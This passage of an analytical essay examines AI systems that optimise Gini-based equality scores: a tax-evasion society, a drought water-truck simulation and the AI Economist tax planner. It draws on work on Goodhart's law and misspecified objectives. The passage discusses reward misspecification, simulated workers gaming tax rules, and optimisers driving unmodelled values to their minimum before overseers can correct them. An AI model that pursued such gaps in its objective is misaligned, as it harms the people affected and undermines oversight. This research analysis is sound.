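| Redistribution | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Detection | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Fine | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.31 |

For fairness, redistribution matters about as much as detection and fines, which fits the account of how those norms trap evaders. For equality, most of the effect is attributed to the tax. Montes and Sierra infer that the wealth distribution narrows as soon as the agents have paid their taxes. In 2021, they added that nearly equal payouts would then only raise everyone's wealth by a similar amount.

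That is true of the absolute gaps between agents but not of the Gini index. Five law-abiding agents with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, the midpoints of the five groups at the start, have an index of 0.32. After paying the tax under the equality norms, they have 8, 21.3, 37, 45.5 and 65.7, and the index is 0.315. It falls to 0.208 only when the program pays out the fund, because a similar payment to everyone is proportionally larger for poorer agents.

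Redistribution gets little credit because the baseline already contains equal payouts. But without taxes or fines the fund is empty, so the society stays the same however the fund is divided. A baseline that gave the whole fund to the richest group would also meet Montes and Sierra's requirement. The next table gives the Shapley values of the tax and redistribution norms for the five agents after one round, under each baseline.

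| Baseline division of the fund | Tax | Redistribution |
|---|---|---|
| A fifth to each group | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| Everything to the richest group | −0.03 | 0.25 |

The norms and their joint effect are the same in both rows. A designer who read only the first row might conclude that the payouts hardly matter, and so change them. Montes and Sierra say they have no systematic way to find a suitable baseline.

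A norm with a Shapley value of zero can still be useful. The tax norm has a value of 0.00 for the combined score, but Montes and Sierra found that adding a norm to this set sometimes lowers the alignment, so the tax may help in some combinations and do harm in others.

### Whether the two values are compatible

The second check is compatibility. Values are compatible to degree d under a set of norms if the norms' alignment with each value is at least d. Montes and Sierra also searched for the norms that make d as high as possible, and the last row of the next table shows these norms.

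| Norms | Equality | Fairness | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.34 | −0.59 | −0.22 |
| Best for equality | 0.95 | −0.28 | −0.26 |
| Best for fairness | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Best for combined score | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Highest compatibility | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.56 |

The baseline that Montes and Sierra reported in 2022 casts doubt on their 2021 conclusion that pursuing equality harms fairness, while pursuing fairness is fairly good for equality. Compared with the unregulated society, the equality norms raise the fairness score by 0.31, and the fairness norms raise the equality score by 0.26. The fairness score under the equality norms is negative, at −0.28, because fewer than half of the evaders are in the poorest group, but at the start only about a fifth were. The effects are still somewhat asymmetric, since the fairness norms close 39 per cent of the distance to a perfect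 equality score and the equality norms close only 19 per cent of the distance to a perfect fairness score.

The formulas allow equality and fairness to score close to 1 at the same time. If 190 honest agents had 50 each and the ten evaders had 49, the scores would be 0.998 for equality and 1 for fairness. So the conflict in the table comes from the limits of these four norms or of the search. The example also shows that fairness can score 1 even when punishment is slight, since these evaders lose only 2 per cent of their wealth.

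A more serious fault of the combined score is that when one score is positive and the other negative, raising the positive one makes their product worse. The equality norms beat the baseline on both values, yet their combined score is lower, at −0.26 against −0.22. An agent that relied on this score would choose no norms over norms that improve both equality and fairness. Multiplying the two scores therefore violates the weak Pareto principle, as Szabo and Modgil's methods also can.

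The norms with the highest compatibility have the largest fine, 85 per cent, but score lower for fairness than the norms chosen for the combined score. In the plotted run, they split the society into a group with more than 50 units of wealth and a group with less, and all the evaders are in the poorer group. An equality score of 0.74 corresponds to a Gini index of 0.13. At that index, if the two groups were the same size and wealth were equal within each, each member of the richer group would own 1.7 times as much as each member of the poorer one. A designer who thinks a divided society is worse than a gradual spread of wealth with the same index would have to add a penalty for division to the formula.

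Compatibility also depends on the scales. Suppose the designer had scored equality as 1 − G instead of 1 − 2G. The norms for the combined score would then score 0.855 on equality and 0.88 on fairness, so the values would be compatible to degree 0.855. The last set in the table would score 0.87 and 0.74, so its degree would be only 0.74. This reverses the order of the two sets, although no agent's wealth has changed. Montes and Sierra limit both scores to the range from −1 to 1 to make values comparable, but this doesn't make a gain of 0.1 equally important on each.

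### Assigning support for values directly

A designer could also skip the simulation and state how strongly each norm supports each value. Montes and Sierra attribute this approach to Marc Serramia and colleagues, whose program uses a table of these judgements to choose among ready-made norms. *Automating decision making to help establish norm-based regulations* (2017) describes a program of this type, which selects a subset of candidate norms that respects the relations between them. It can also factor in the norms' costs and the moral values they support.

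Montes and Sierra object that the judgements enter the program without further justification. They want evidence of a norm's effects, and their own experiment is a good argument for requiring it. In the simulation, fines for evaders and shares of a common fund contribute about equally to the fairness score, although most people would probably say that the fines support fairness and the shares have little to do with it.

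Direct judgements have an advantage when people object to the means. Someone might consider it unfair to withhold money from honest poor agents to trap a few evaders, however well that works. A designer could record this judgement as low support for fairness, whereas the practice scores well under the outcome formula. Anyone can also read a table of judgements and dispute an entry, which is harder with the average of 500 simulated runs.

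Adding up support can let several norms that promote a less important value outweigh one that promotes a more important value. If privacy has a weight of 3 and convenience a weight of 2, the program will choose two norms that fully support convenience over one that fully supports privacy, by 4 to 3. Riad, de Carvalho and Golpayegani (2023), who adapted the tax society to several values at once, identify this weakness in the earlier work of Serramia's group in *Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System*. They report that the group's later methods instead rank sets of norms by the order of people's preferences.

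### Five values at once

Riad and colleagues keep the four norms and give different values to different parts of the society. The government wants equality and the middle group wants fairness, both measured with the same formulas as before. The richest group wants the largest possible share of all wealth, the second-richest wants to gain as much as possible from the fund, and the poorest wants a low tax rate. The second-poorest group has no value of its own.

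Riad and colleagues keep the five scores separate. Their algorithms look for sets of norms for which no other set is at least as good on every value and better on at least one. They compared four such algorithms over 30 runs each. NSGA-II had the best average results with two values, and MOEA/DD had the best with five. The table shows the solutions that scored highest on four of the five values.

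| Solution with the best score for | Equality | Wealth share of richest group | Gain of second-richest group | 1 − tax rate of poorest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 0.9996 | 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| Wealth share of richest group | −0.60 | 0.999 | 0.53 | 0.02 |
| Gain of second-richest group | −0.49 | 0.86 | 1.05 | 1.00 |
| Low tax for poorest group | −0.23 | 0.65 | 1.04 | 1.00 |

In the second row, the richest fifth owns 99.9 per cent of the wealth and the poorest group pays tax at 98 per cent. No other solution beats this one on every value, so it counts among the best solutions, alongside the nearly equal society in the first row. The method rules out wasteful norms but does not choose between the groups, a choice Riad and colleagues leave to a decision-maker's priorities.

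The table omits fairness because the reported scores can't be right. They go up to 7, but the formula 2p − 1 cannot exceed 1. A score of 7 would require the poorest group to contain four times as many evaders as the whole society. Riad and colleagues report that putting all the evaders in the poorest group barely reduces equality. The example with 49 and 50 shows that this is mathematically possible, but their fairness figures are poor evidence for it until someone explains the scale.

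The equality scores are more plausible. If one fifth of the agents hold all the wealth in equal shares, the Gini index is 0.8 and the score is −0.6, as in the second row. The first row suggests that Montes and Sierra's score of 0.95 was some way below the maximum. However, the experiments differ because Riad and colleagues vary the number of evaders at random.

The agents' values also depend on wealth alone. An agent that moves from the middle group to the richest stops counting towards the demand for fairness and starts counting towards the demand for a larger share of wealth. Some people do change their views when they become rich, but the researchers built this change into the model without asking people about their values.

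## Sharing water between villages in a drought

Montes and Sierra scored only the distribution of wealth at the end of each simulated run. With water, the distribution during the run matters more, because a fair distribution next month does not help people who run out this week. In *Algorithms for learning value-aligned policies considering admissibility relaxation*, Holgado-Sánchez, Arias and colleagues (2024) simulated a drought in which a tanker truck supplies four villages, and they used the Gini index to score equity after every move of the truck. The index is also popular in disaster relief. *Revisiting Gini for equitable humanitarian logistics* (2021) lists studies that applied it to locating shelters and allocating vaccines.

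The truck holds 60,000 litres and takes about an hour to reach a neighbouring village or the reservoir. It can return to the reservoir only when it is empty. People use more water when their village has plenty in reserve, partly because they start to irrigate.

| Inhabitants | Hourly use per person when water is scarce | Reserve per person above which use rises | Hourly use above that level |
|---|---|---|---|
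| 25 | 4 litres | 350 litres | 100 litres |
| 260 | 3.5 litres | 250 litres | 9 litres |
| 1,000 | 3.5 litres | 350 litres | 50 litres |
| 1,050 | 3.5 litres | 100 litres | 16 litres |

To score a state, the program lists each person's share of their village's reserve and calculates 1 − G for the 2,335 numbers. This assumes that everyone in a village has equal access to its water. The program uses the exact value of every reserve, so it avoids the errors that can mislead an agent near a threshold.

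### Three rules for acceptable moves

Under the strictest rule, called "local", the truck always makes the move that leads to the highest score in the next step. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues connect this rule with legal requirements to ensure equity at all times during a drought.

The second rule also allows any move that leads to a score within ε of the best one available. ε is 0.1, so if the best move leads to 0.85, the truck may choose any move that leads to at least 0.75. This lets it accept a slightly less equal distribution now for a more equal one later. But it may give up to 0.1 at every step, and these losses could add up.

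The third rule requires the score to stay at or above a threshold τ, set at 0.7. *On admissible behaviours for goal-oriented decision-making of value-aware agents* (Holgado-Sánchez, Arias and colleagues, 2023) had already proposed restricting agents to "value-admissible behaviours" of this general kind.

### Two algorithms that look ahead

The local rule needs no training, because the program can calculate the score after each possible move. To let the program plan further ahead, the researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from the rewards that follow. The reward here is the equity score after each move.

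The first algorithm, ε-ADQL, estimates how good each move is for the long-run average score. It keeps two tables of these estimates and uses each to correct the other, which reduces a bias in ordinary versions of the method. The truck then makes the move with the highest combined estimate that the ε rule allows.

The second algorithm, ε-CADQL, also subtracts a penalty λ from the reward whenever the score falls below τ. The penalty starts at zero, so the program can explore freely, and grows as violations occur. Its upper limit is the average score divided by the average share of steps with a violation.

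Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues say this guarantees that the program prefers any path without violations to any path with them, but the formula does not support that. With an average score of 0.82 and violations in 5.6 per cent of steps, which are typical of their results, λ can be at most 14.6. A path that averages 0.90 and violates the threshold in one step out of 200 would then lose 0.07 and score 0.83, beating a path that averages 0.80 and never violates the threshold.

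### Results

In the main test, the village of 25 starts with no water, the village of 260 has 300 litres per person, and the two large villages have 200. The run ends when the truck has distributed three million litres.

| Policy | Average score | Violations of τ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Local rule | 0.71 | Many |
| ε-ADQL | 0.842 | One, at about step 40 |
| ε-CADQL | 0.812 | None |

The researchers also averaged the results over 1,000 random starting states and included a program that had trained without the ε limit but had to obey it in the test. They then reduced ε to 0.01 without retraining the programs.

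| Policy | Score, ε = 0.1 | Steps with violations | Score, ε = 0.01 | Steps with violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without the ε limit | 0.86 | 3.65% | Below 0.81 | At least 18% |
| ε-ADQL | About 0.82 | About 5.6% | Below 0.81 | At least 18% |
| ε-CADQL | About 0.82 | About 5.6% | 0.84 | 3.56% |

The penalty brought no clear benefit at the original ε but helped a lot when the truck had fewer moves to choose from. No program kept the score above τ all the time. Some violations were unavoidable because each village started with a random reserve between 0 and 600 litres per person. If the two large villages were equal in size and made up the whole population, about a quarter of the starting states would already score below 0.7.

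### The village with no water

Under the local rule, the truck never visited the village of 25 people in the main test. The village started with no water, so its inhabitants had none for the entire run.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues explain that a delivery would briefly give this small village far too much. Suppose the village of 25 has no water and the other three have 200 litres per person. If the truck empties a full tank there, each of the 25 people has 2,400 litres and the score is 0.896. If it empties the tank in the village of 1,050 instead, the score is higher, at 0.927, although 25 people still have nothing. A program that looks ahead can account for the small village using up most of its surplus within a day. With a delivery of 15,000 litres, the smallest in the experiment, the village of 25 would be the better choice even for the next step, at 0.979 against 0.972.

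A more basic problem is that the score hardly changes when a small village has no water. If a share p of the population has nothing, then

score = (1 − p) × score of everyone else

Here p is 25/2,335, or 0.011. If everyone else has equal amounts, G is also 0.011 and the score is 0.989, so the distribution would pass even with τ at 0.98. Leaving these 25 people out of the calculation would have raised the local rule's average only from 0.71 to about 0.72, so its low score must have come mainly from inequality among the other three villages. The researchers note that the village of 260 received too much water.

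With ε-CADQL, the truck brought water to all four villages, but τ did not require this. The truck could have skipped the village of 25 as long as the other three scored at least 0.708 among themselves.

To protect this village by raising τ, a designer would have to set it above 0.989, which would also rule out many harmless differences. For example, if the 1,050 people in the largest village had 209 litres each and everyone else had 200, the score would also be 0.989.

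### Counting people or counting villages

The designer could instead calculate the Gini index from four numbers, one for each village. The next table compares the two methods when one village has no water and everyone else has equal amounts.

| Village with no water | Score counting people | Score counting villages |
|---|---|---|
| 25 inhabitants | 0.989 | 0.75 |
| 260 inhabitants | 0.889 | 0.75 |
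| 1,000 inhabitants | 0.572 | 0.75 |
| 1,050 inhabitants | 0.550 | 0.75 |

Counting villages makes the neglect of the smallest one much more visible, but a distribution that leaves 1,050 people without water would now pass a threshold of 0.7. All four cases would fail a threshold of 0.8. The starting state of the main test scores 0.943 counting people and 0.679 counting villages, so it would pass the 0.7 threshold only under the first method.

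Thirst affects individuals, which is a good reason to count people rather than villages. A count of villages gives one person in the village of 25 as much weight as 42 people in the largest. It also depends on administrative boundaries. If the authorities split the largest village in two, the score with the smallest village left out would rise from 0.75 to 0.80, although nobody would receive more water.

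*Integrating equity and justice principles in water resources modeling and management* (Yalew, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) gives a hypothetical example in which the unit matters even more. Three irrigation schemes share 15 million cubic metres of water equally, so each gets 5 million. In one scheme, a single commercial farmer gets all of it, while in another, 1,000 smallholders get 5,000 cubic metres each. A designer could call it egalitarian to split the water equally between schemes or between farmers.

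The choice of unit is part of what equity means here, so it belongs to the value's grounding. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues have since worked on learning groundings from people's preferences (*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

### Having enough

Counting villages would still not make the score reflect how much water people have. If everyone has 5 litres, the score is a perfect 1 by either method, although 5 litres would last less than an hour and a half even at the scarcity rate. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues cite a basic need of 50 to 100 litres per person per day.

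The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defended the sufficiency view in *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987). It holds that morality is concerned with whether each person has enough, and that once everyone does, it does not matter morally whether some have more than others. In one of his examples, ten people each need five units of food or medicine to survive, but only forty units are available. If the units are split equally, each person gets four and everyone dies, whereas an unequal split could save eight.

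The priority view, which the philosopher Derek Parfit named, holds that a benefit matters more the worse off the recipient is, with no cut-off. Parfit compared being worse off to living at a high altitude, where people would find it just as hard to breathe if nobody lived lower down. On this view, a thirsty person's claim to water does not depend on whether anyone else has more.

The table compares the three views. For the sufficiency view, it shows how many people have at least 50 litres in reserve. For the priority view, it shows the average of the square roots of each person's litres, a simple formula in which an extra litre counts for more when someone has less.

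| Litres per person, smallest to largest village | 1 − G | People with at least 50 litres | Average square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 1 | 0 | 2.2 |
| 60, 60, 60, 60 | 1 | 2,335 | 7.7 |
| 0, 200, 200, 200 | 0.989 | 2,310 | 14.0 |
| 400, 350, 300, 300 | 0.981 | 2,335 | 17.5 |

The equity score ranks the last row lowest, although everyone there has more water than anyone in the other rows. The sufficiency view treats the second and last rows as equally good, and the priority view prefers the last. (Strictly, the priority view is about how well people's lives go, not about litres. Someone who simply wants water to do the most good would also send it to the thirsty, because drinking matters more than watering a garden. The priority view adds that helping the worse off matters more even when the benefit is the same size.)

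People who think inequality is bad in itself also face the levelling-down objection, which is that they must see some good in making the better-off worse off even when nobody gains. According to Parfit (2012), they can't escape this objection by replying that levelling down is still worse overall.

Neither of the other views would automatically protect the village of 25. When only that village has no water, 98.9 per cent of people have enough, so a target of 98 per cent would still be met. The square-root formula would also send a full tank to the village of 1,050 when the others have 200 litres per person, because small gains for many people add up to more than a large gain for 25. A formula that gives much greater priority to people with nothing would send the tank to the village of 25 instead. To protect small groups, a designer can require enough water for every person or village, so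 that a surplus elsewhere cannot make up for a shortage.

### Adding a minimum

A defender of the equity score can reply that the designer only has to require the truck to keep every village above a minimum, then use 1 − G to choose between the remaining options. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues seem to want something like this. They write that an agent should not consider any distribution that at some point leaves people without enough water for basic needs, even if it is equitable on average. But all three of their rules depend only on the equity score, so none imposes a minimum.

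The second algorithm would need few changes. It could apply the penalty whenever a village's reserve fell below the minimum, and its tables would need finer categories, because they put 5 and 70 litres per person in the same one. The truck has enough capacity, since the four villages together use 8,185 litres an hour when water is scarce, and it can deliver up to 30,000 an hour if it makes round trips to a village next to the reservoir.

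Some schemes already work this way. Yalew and colleagues describe a World Bank drought project in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh in which farmers with wells share them with farmers who have none. Every plot in the area is entitled to enough water to get through dry spells in the main growing season. After that, the well owners may irrigate a second crop or trade their water.

People also disagree about what the minimum should be. The United Nations describes the human right to water as a right to between 50 and 100 litres per person per day. Gleick (1996) recommended a standard of 50, while Spanish regulations set a minimum objective of 100. Chile had a legal dispute over the same two figures. In a court document from the Poder Judicial de Chile, the regional health authority says an increase in tanker deliveries to 100 litres a day was an error, which it corrected to 50 in April 2020.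 In March 2021, the Supreme Court ordered 100 litres per person for communities in the drought-stricken province of Petorca.

The minimum also does not settle who should get water when the truck cannot bring everyone up to it. Suppose the truck has 10,000 litres left and the minimum is 50 litres per person. One village has 1,000 people with 40 litres each, and another has 260 people with none. The truck can bring all 1,000 up to the minimum or give the 260 about 38 litres each, which leaves them below it. The first option is better under a rule that counts people with enough. The two are equal under a rule that adds up everyone's shortfall, since either delivery reduces the total by 10,000 litres. The second option is better under the priority view, and it also gives a higher 1 − G.

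I think the reply works, but accepting it means accepting that 1 − G alone does not measure equity. An egalitarian can accept this, because hardly anyone thinks equality is the only thing that matters. On that view, 1 is the right score for equality when everyone gets 5 litres. The mistake is to treat that score as a complete measure of equity, which Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues define as a fair distribution.

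Adding a minimum also leaves open whether inequality above it matters. *Why not More Equality?* explains why many egalitarians are puzzled by the idea that justice requires nothing more once everyone has enough. Some people may still have more than others without a good reason, such as extra effort, to justify it. Suppose the village of 25 has exactly 50 litres per person and everyone else has 400. Frankfurt would not object, provided that 50 litres is enough. An egalitarian probably would, but the score counting people is 0.991, so anyone using it to route the truck would have little reason to close the gap.

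## The AI Economist: equality multiplied by productivity

In the drought simulation, the equity score is perfect when everyone has 5 litres, because the Gini index does not depend on the total amount. A designer can account for the total by multiplying it by an equality score. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) trained a program to set income taxes to maximise this product. Their system is probably the best-known one that optimises a Gini-based objective. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) published a revised version of the paper under the same main title in *Science Advances*.

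### The workers and the planner

The simulated economy is a grid where workers collect wood and stone, trade them for coins, and build houses. A house takes one unit of each material and earns its builder coins. The 2020 version has four workers, who earn 11.3, 13.3, 16.5 and 22.2 coins per house. Moving, collecting, trading and building all require labour. A worker's utility falls as its labour increases and rises as it gains coins, though each extra coin adds less than the one before.

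Each run has ten tax years. At the start of each year, a program called the planner sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets. At the end, it collects the tax and pays it back to the workers in equal shares. The planner observes everyone's coins and materials but not their skills, so it cannot base taxes on how much workers could earn.

The workers and the planner all learn by reinforcement learning, and each side keeps changing the problem the other has to solve. A tax rate that raises a lot of money today may raise little once the workers adapt to it. If the planner tries very high rates too early, the workers may learn not to work. Zheng and colleagues therefore trained the workers without taxes first, then gradually raised the highest permitted rate from 10 to 100 per cent. In 2022 they also made the planner's early rates largely random, so that the workers could practise responding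 to many different taxes.

The workers learned to specialise, although nobody programmed them to. Those with low building skill collected materials and sold them to the best builder.

### The gains over other tax systems

The planner's objective is

score = [1 − G × n/(n − 1)] × total coins

where G is the Gini index of the coins that the n workers hold after tax and redistribution. The first factor is 1 when all have the same amount and 0 when one worker has everything.

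Zheng and colleagues compared the planner with three other systems. The "free market" has no taxes. The US federal schedule uses the 2018 rates for a single person, which rise from 10 to 37 per cent. The third system is a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez:

rate = (1 − w)/(1 − w + a × e)

Here w is the average weight that society gives to extra income for people above a certain income, and a depends on the shape of the income distribution above that income. The elasticity e measures how strongly people's earnings respond to tax. If w is 0.25 and a is 2, the rate is 27 per cent when e is 1 but only 11 per cent when e is 3, because people cut back their work much more.

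In the 2020 results, the planner scored 16 per cent more than the Saez formula, which came second. Equality was 47 per cent higher than under the free market and productivity was 11 per cent lower, so their product was about 31 per cent higher. The 2022 article also reports results for a planner trained on a different objective, the average utility of workers weighted by the inverse of their incomes. The table shows the planner's approximate gains over the Saez formula in that article's main setting.

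| Objective | 4 workers | 10 workers |
|---|---|---|
| Equality × productivity | 12% | 8.6% |
| Utility weighted by inverse income | 8% | 2% |

The first row favours the planner because the Saez formula was not designed to maximise equality times productivity. The second row is the closer comparison, because Zheng and colleagues gave the formula weights inversely proportional to income. In that row, the gain with ten workers is small.

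To give the formula its best results, Zheng and colleagues used an elasticity of about 3, although a standard statistical estimate put it at about 0.87. They attribute the mismatch mainly to trade, since the formula assumes that one worker's response to a tax does not affect the others. In a simpler economy where 100 workers each make a single decision and do not trade, the planner and the formula produced nearly the same tax rates. This is good evidence that the learning method works, and that the planner's advantage elsewhere comes from the more complicated economy.

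The objective also affected the ranking of the other systems. The Saez formula always beat the US schedule on weighted utility, but the US schedule often scored higher on equality times productivity, especially with ten workers. A government comparing the two would first have to choose between the objectives.

Zheng and colleagues also tested one of the learned tax schedules on people in 2020. They recruited participants online, put them in groups of four and paid them according to their utility in the game. They left out trading because they found no interface that people could use well enough. The planner's schedule did about as well as the Saez and US schedules on equality times productivity, and only its lead over the free market was statistically significant. It beat all three on weighted utility. The researchers say they do not endorse the schedule for the real economy.

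### How the workers avoided tax

High earners learned to lower their tax by alternating between years of high and low income. This worked because the planner's schedule had low rates in some of the upper brackets. If the rate is 50 per cent on the first 100 coins and 20 per cent above that, a worker who earns 100 in each of two years pays 100 in tax, while one who earns 200 in one year and nothing in the other pays 70. Zheng and colleagues did not see this under the US schedule, where rates rise with income.

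They call this tax gaming and distinguish it from evasion, because the workers cannot hide income. Unlike the evaders in Montes and Sierra's society, who refuse to pay, these workers pay everything they owe. As gaming increased, the planner lost more revenue but still collected more than the other systems did.

The workers gamed the tax rules but not the planner's score, which depends on the coins they have. An equality score based on each year's income would be less robust because workers who took turns earning a lot would look unequal.

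### Why the richest worker's coins do not count

The objective looks like a balance between two goals, but it is also a weighted sum of incomes. With the incomes sorted upwards, the Gini formula gives

G × n/(n − 1) = Σ(2i − n − 1)x_i / [(n − 1)Σx_i]

Multiplying by the total, Σx_i, cancels the total in the denominator. The score is therefore

Σx_i − Σ(2i − n − 1)x_i/(n − 1) = Σ[2(n − i)/(n − 1)]x_i

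The weight on the i-th poorest person is 2(n − i)/(n − 1). For the richest person, i equals n, so the weight is 0. With five people, the weights are 2, 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 0.

If we draw two different people at random and note the lower of their incomes, the average result is the score divided by n. The richest person never has the lower income, so changing that income does not affect the score as long as the person stays richest.

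Society A, from the comparison of inequality measures, has incomes of 12, 12, 12, 24 and 40. If a fire destroyed 16 of the richest person's income, that person would have 24 left.

| | Before the fire | After the fire |
|---|---|---|
| Incomes | 12, 12, 12, 24, 40 | 12, 12, 12, 24, 24 |
| Total | 100 | 84 |
| Gini index | 0.272 | 0.171 |
| 1 − G × n/(n − 1) | 0.660 | 0.786 |
| Equality × productivity | 66 | 66 |
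| Mean income × (1 − G) | 14.56 | 13.92 |

The gain in equality exactly offsets the loss of income, so the planner would have no reason to prevent the fire. If the fire destroyed 20 instead of 16, the victim would drop to second place and the score would fall to 64.

The last row shows a welfare measure that Amartya Sen proposed in "Real National Income" (1976). It also weights incomes by rank, but for five people the weights are in the ratio 9 : 7 : 5 : 3 : 1 from poorest to richest, so the richest person's income still counts and the fire lowers welfare. The two measures differ only because Zheng and colleagues multiply G by n/(n − 1), which makes the maximum of the index exactly 1 in a small group. This factor removes the richest person from the objective, which is a quarter of the population in an economy of four workers.

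The difference also affects how much of a transfer can be lost before it stops being worth making. Suppose the planner takes 16 from the richest person in A to give to one of the three people with 12, and some of it is lost on the way. Under the planner's score, the transfer is worth making if any amount arrives. Under Sen's measure, at least a fifth, or 3.2, must arrive, because the recipient moves ahead of the other two and then has a weight of 5. In a large country the two measures are nearly the same, and both give an extra pound for the richest 1 per cent about a hundredth of the weight of an average pound.

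With a zero weight, the richest worker still matters as a source of money for the others, so the planner does not take everything that worker has. If it did, the worker would stop building, and the others would lose both the tax revenue and their best customer. When the planner raised the rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins, the best builder bought fewer materials and the two least skilled workers earned less, although their own incomes were far below that bracket. In Saez's formula, a zero weight for the people at the top gives a rate of 1/(1 + a × e), which raises the most revenue from them. In the example above, that rate is 33 per cent instead of 27.

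The objective also omits labour. Two tax schedules that leave everyone with the same coins get the same score, even if one makes everybody work twice as hard.

### Levelling down

The fire is a case of levelling down, so people who think inequality is bad in itself must find the fire good in one respect. Many people find this implication absurd. Derek Parfit, who named the levelling-down objection in his lecture "Equality or Priority?" (1991), had such disasters in mind.

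The philosopher Larry Temkin, who defended equality in *Inequality* (1993) and later essays, accepted the implication. He thought that blinding every sighted person would make the world better in one respect, since people would be more equal, but that it would be terrible to do because equality is not all that matters. In his view, people who are sure that levelling down is not better in any respect rely on a principle he called the Slogan: one situation cannot be better or worse than another in any respect unless it is better or worse for somebody in some respect.

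Temkin argued that the Slogan is false. Suppose one policy uses up the world's resources and another conserves them, and different people will be born depending on which we choose. If we use up the resources, the people born later have poor lives that are still worth living. They can't complain that they would have been better off under the other policy, because under that policy they would never have existed. Yet most people think the outcome is worse. In another of his examples, wicked people flourish while good people suffer. Temkin thought this was bad in a way that goes beyond how well or badly anyone's life goes.

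Opponents can deal with the first example by revising the Slogan to compare how well off people are in each outcome, whoever those people turn out to be. On that test, the fire still has nothing in its favour. The example of the wicked is harder to answer, but it will persuade only those who already believe that people can deserve to do well or badly. Temkin's reply therefore shows that the objection needs a premise people can reasonably reject, but not that inequality is bad in itself.

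Temkin and Parfit agree that levelling down makes things worse overall, which matters more to a designer than this dispute. Sen's measure also falls under levelling down. If only the richest person becomes poorer, the planner's score doesn't change, and 1 − G alone improves.

The alternative utility objective that Zheng and colleagues used can also reward levelling down. In the trial with people, they weighted each participant's utility by the inverse of their final coins, and scaled the weights to add up to 1. Suppose that utility is the square root of a person's coins, ignoring labour. Two people with 4 and 36 coins have utilities of 2 and 6 and weights of 0.9 and 0.1, so the score is 2.4. If the richer person has 100 coins instead, their utility rises to 10 but their weight falls to about 0.04, and the score falls to 2.31. Destroying 64 of that person's coins would therefore raise the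 score. A designer can prevent this by fixing the weights before comparing outcomes.

### Goodhart's law

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once a government uses it for control. He was writing about monetary policy, where the authorities hoped to steer the economy through stable relationships between money and other quantities. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave Goodhart's law its popular form in 1997, writing that when a measure becomes a target, it is no longer a good measure.

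David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant later separated four ways this can happen, and all four could affect an agent that targets the Gini index. An agent that tries thousands of tax rules and keeps the one with the lowest estimated index will tend to pick a rule whose estimate was too low by chance. A low index may go with good lives in the countries we know but not in a society where everyone is destitute. Low inequality may go with high trust between citizens only because good institutions cause both, in which case lowering the index alone will not create trust. And people may work against the agent, for example by splitting a fortune between several accounts.

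Better data would help with the first and last of these problems but not much with the fire, where the agent has exact data on every income but its objective leaves something out.

### What happens when an objective is incomplete

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied this situation mathematically. In their model, people value several attributes of the world and want more of each, but resources are limited, so once they are fully used, more of one attribute means less of another. A robot is given an objective that includes only some of these attributes and maximizes it.

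One of their examples is a website that recommends content. Its four attributes, which count equally, are advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. If the first two start at 1 and the others at 7, the total is 16. A program that maximises only revenue and engagement at first raises the total, which reaches 20 when all four are at 5. If it continues, revenue and engagement end up at about 7.1 each and the other two at 0, and the total falls to 14.1.

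Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the objective ends up at its minimum. By their main theorem, people will end up worse off than any given level, whichever attributes the objective leaves out, if roughly two conditions hold. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it impossible or undesirable, and at least one missing attribute must be able to become bad enough. Diminishing returns and rising costs are typical reasons for the first condition to hold. On the website, the damage is limited if diversity and well-being cannot fall below 0.

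The tax planner meets these assumptions only in part. The richest worker's coins are like a missing attribute, but only until that worker drops to second place, when the coins start to count. Labour is missing altogether. However, the robot in the theorem controls every attribute directly, while the planner only sets taxes, and the workers stop working when the effort is no longer worth it to them. A planner that could order people to work would be much closer to the robot.

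*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that including the wrong thing in an objective can do as much harm as leaving something out. It considers an objective that gives a small reward for a state that is useful only as a step towards the real goal. Suppose the real goal gives a reward of 100 but is followed by 999 steps with no reward, while waiting at the intermediate state gives 5 per step. The program will wait at the intermediate state forever. Coins are also a means, so an objective that values them for their own sake carries a similar risk.

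Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The robot could keep all the attributes missing from its objective unchanged, but it is hard to avoid affecting things nobody has listed. Alternatively, people could watch the results and replace the objective at regular intervals. This is not enough by itself, because the robot might destroy much of a missing attribute for a tiny gain in the objective before anyone reacts. In the worst case, people can do no better than switch the robot off at once.

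They therefore also assume that the robot is "efficient", meaning that it never changes an attribute more than it needs to for the same result on its objective. Burning 16 coins while the score stays at 66 would violate this rule. An efficient robot is guaranteed to bring improvement close to the starting point if its objective contains the attributes that currently matter most relative to their cost. People then have to update the objective before the robot has moved too far. This is demanding for economic equality, because the people updating the objective would have to agree on what matters most.

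*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) relates such results to the older economic problem of writing a contract for a worker whose actions are hard to observe. Employers also pay for what they can measure and may get less of what they can't.

### Planners that use language models

More recent researchers have replaced the specially trained networks with large language models. In *TaxAgent*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025) simulated 50 households over 120 months, using a language model to make each household's decisions and another to set the taxes. They kept Zheng and colleagues' objective but used average wealth instead of the total. This does not change the ranking of outcomes, so the richest household's wealth again adds nothing to the objective.

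They use language models partly to avoid relying on contentious welfare calculations, but they judge every tax system by equality times productivity, which is itself a contentious welfare calculation. The language model had no clear advantage in the first 40 months and did best after that. The free market had the lowest productivity in their simulation but the highest in *The AI Economist*, so the supposed conflict between equality and productivity depends on the simulated economy as well as on the objective.

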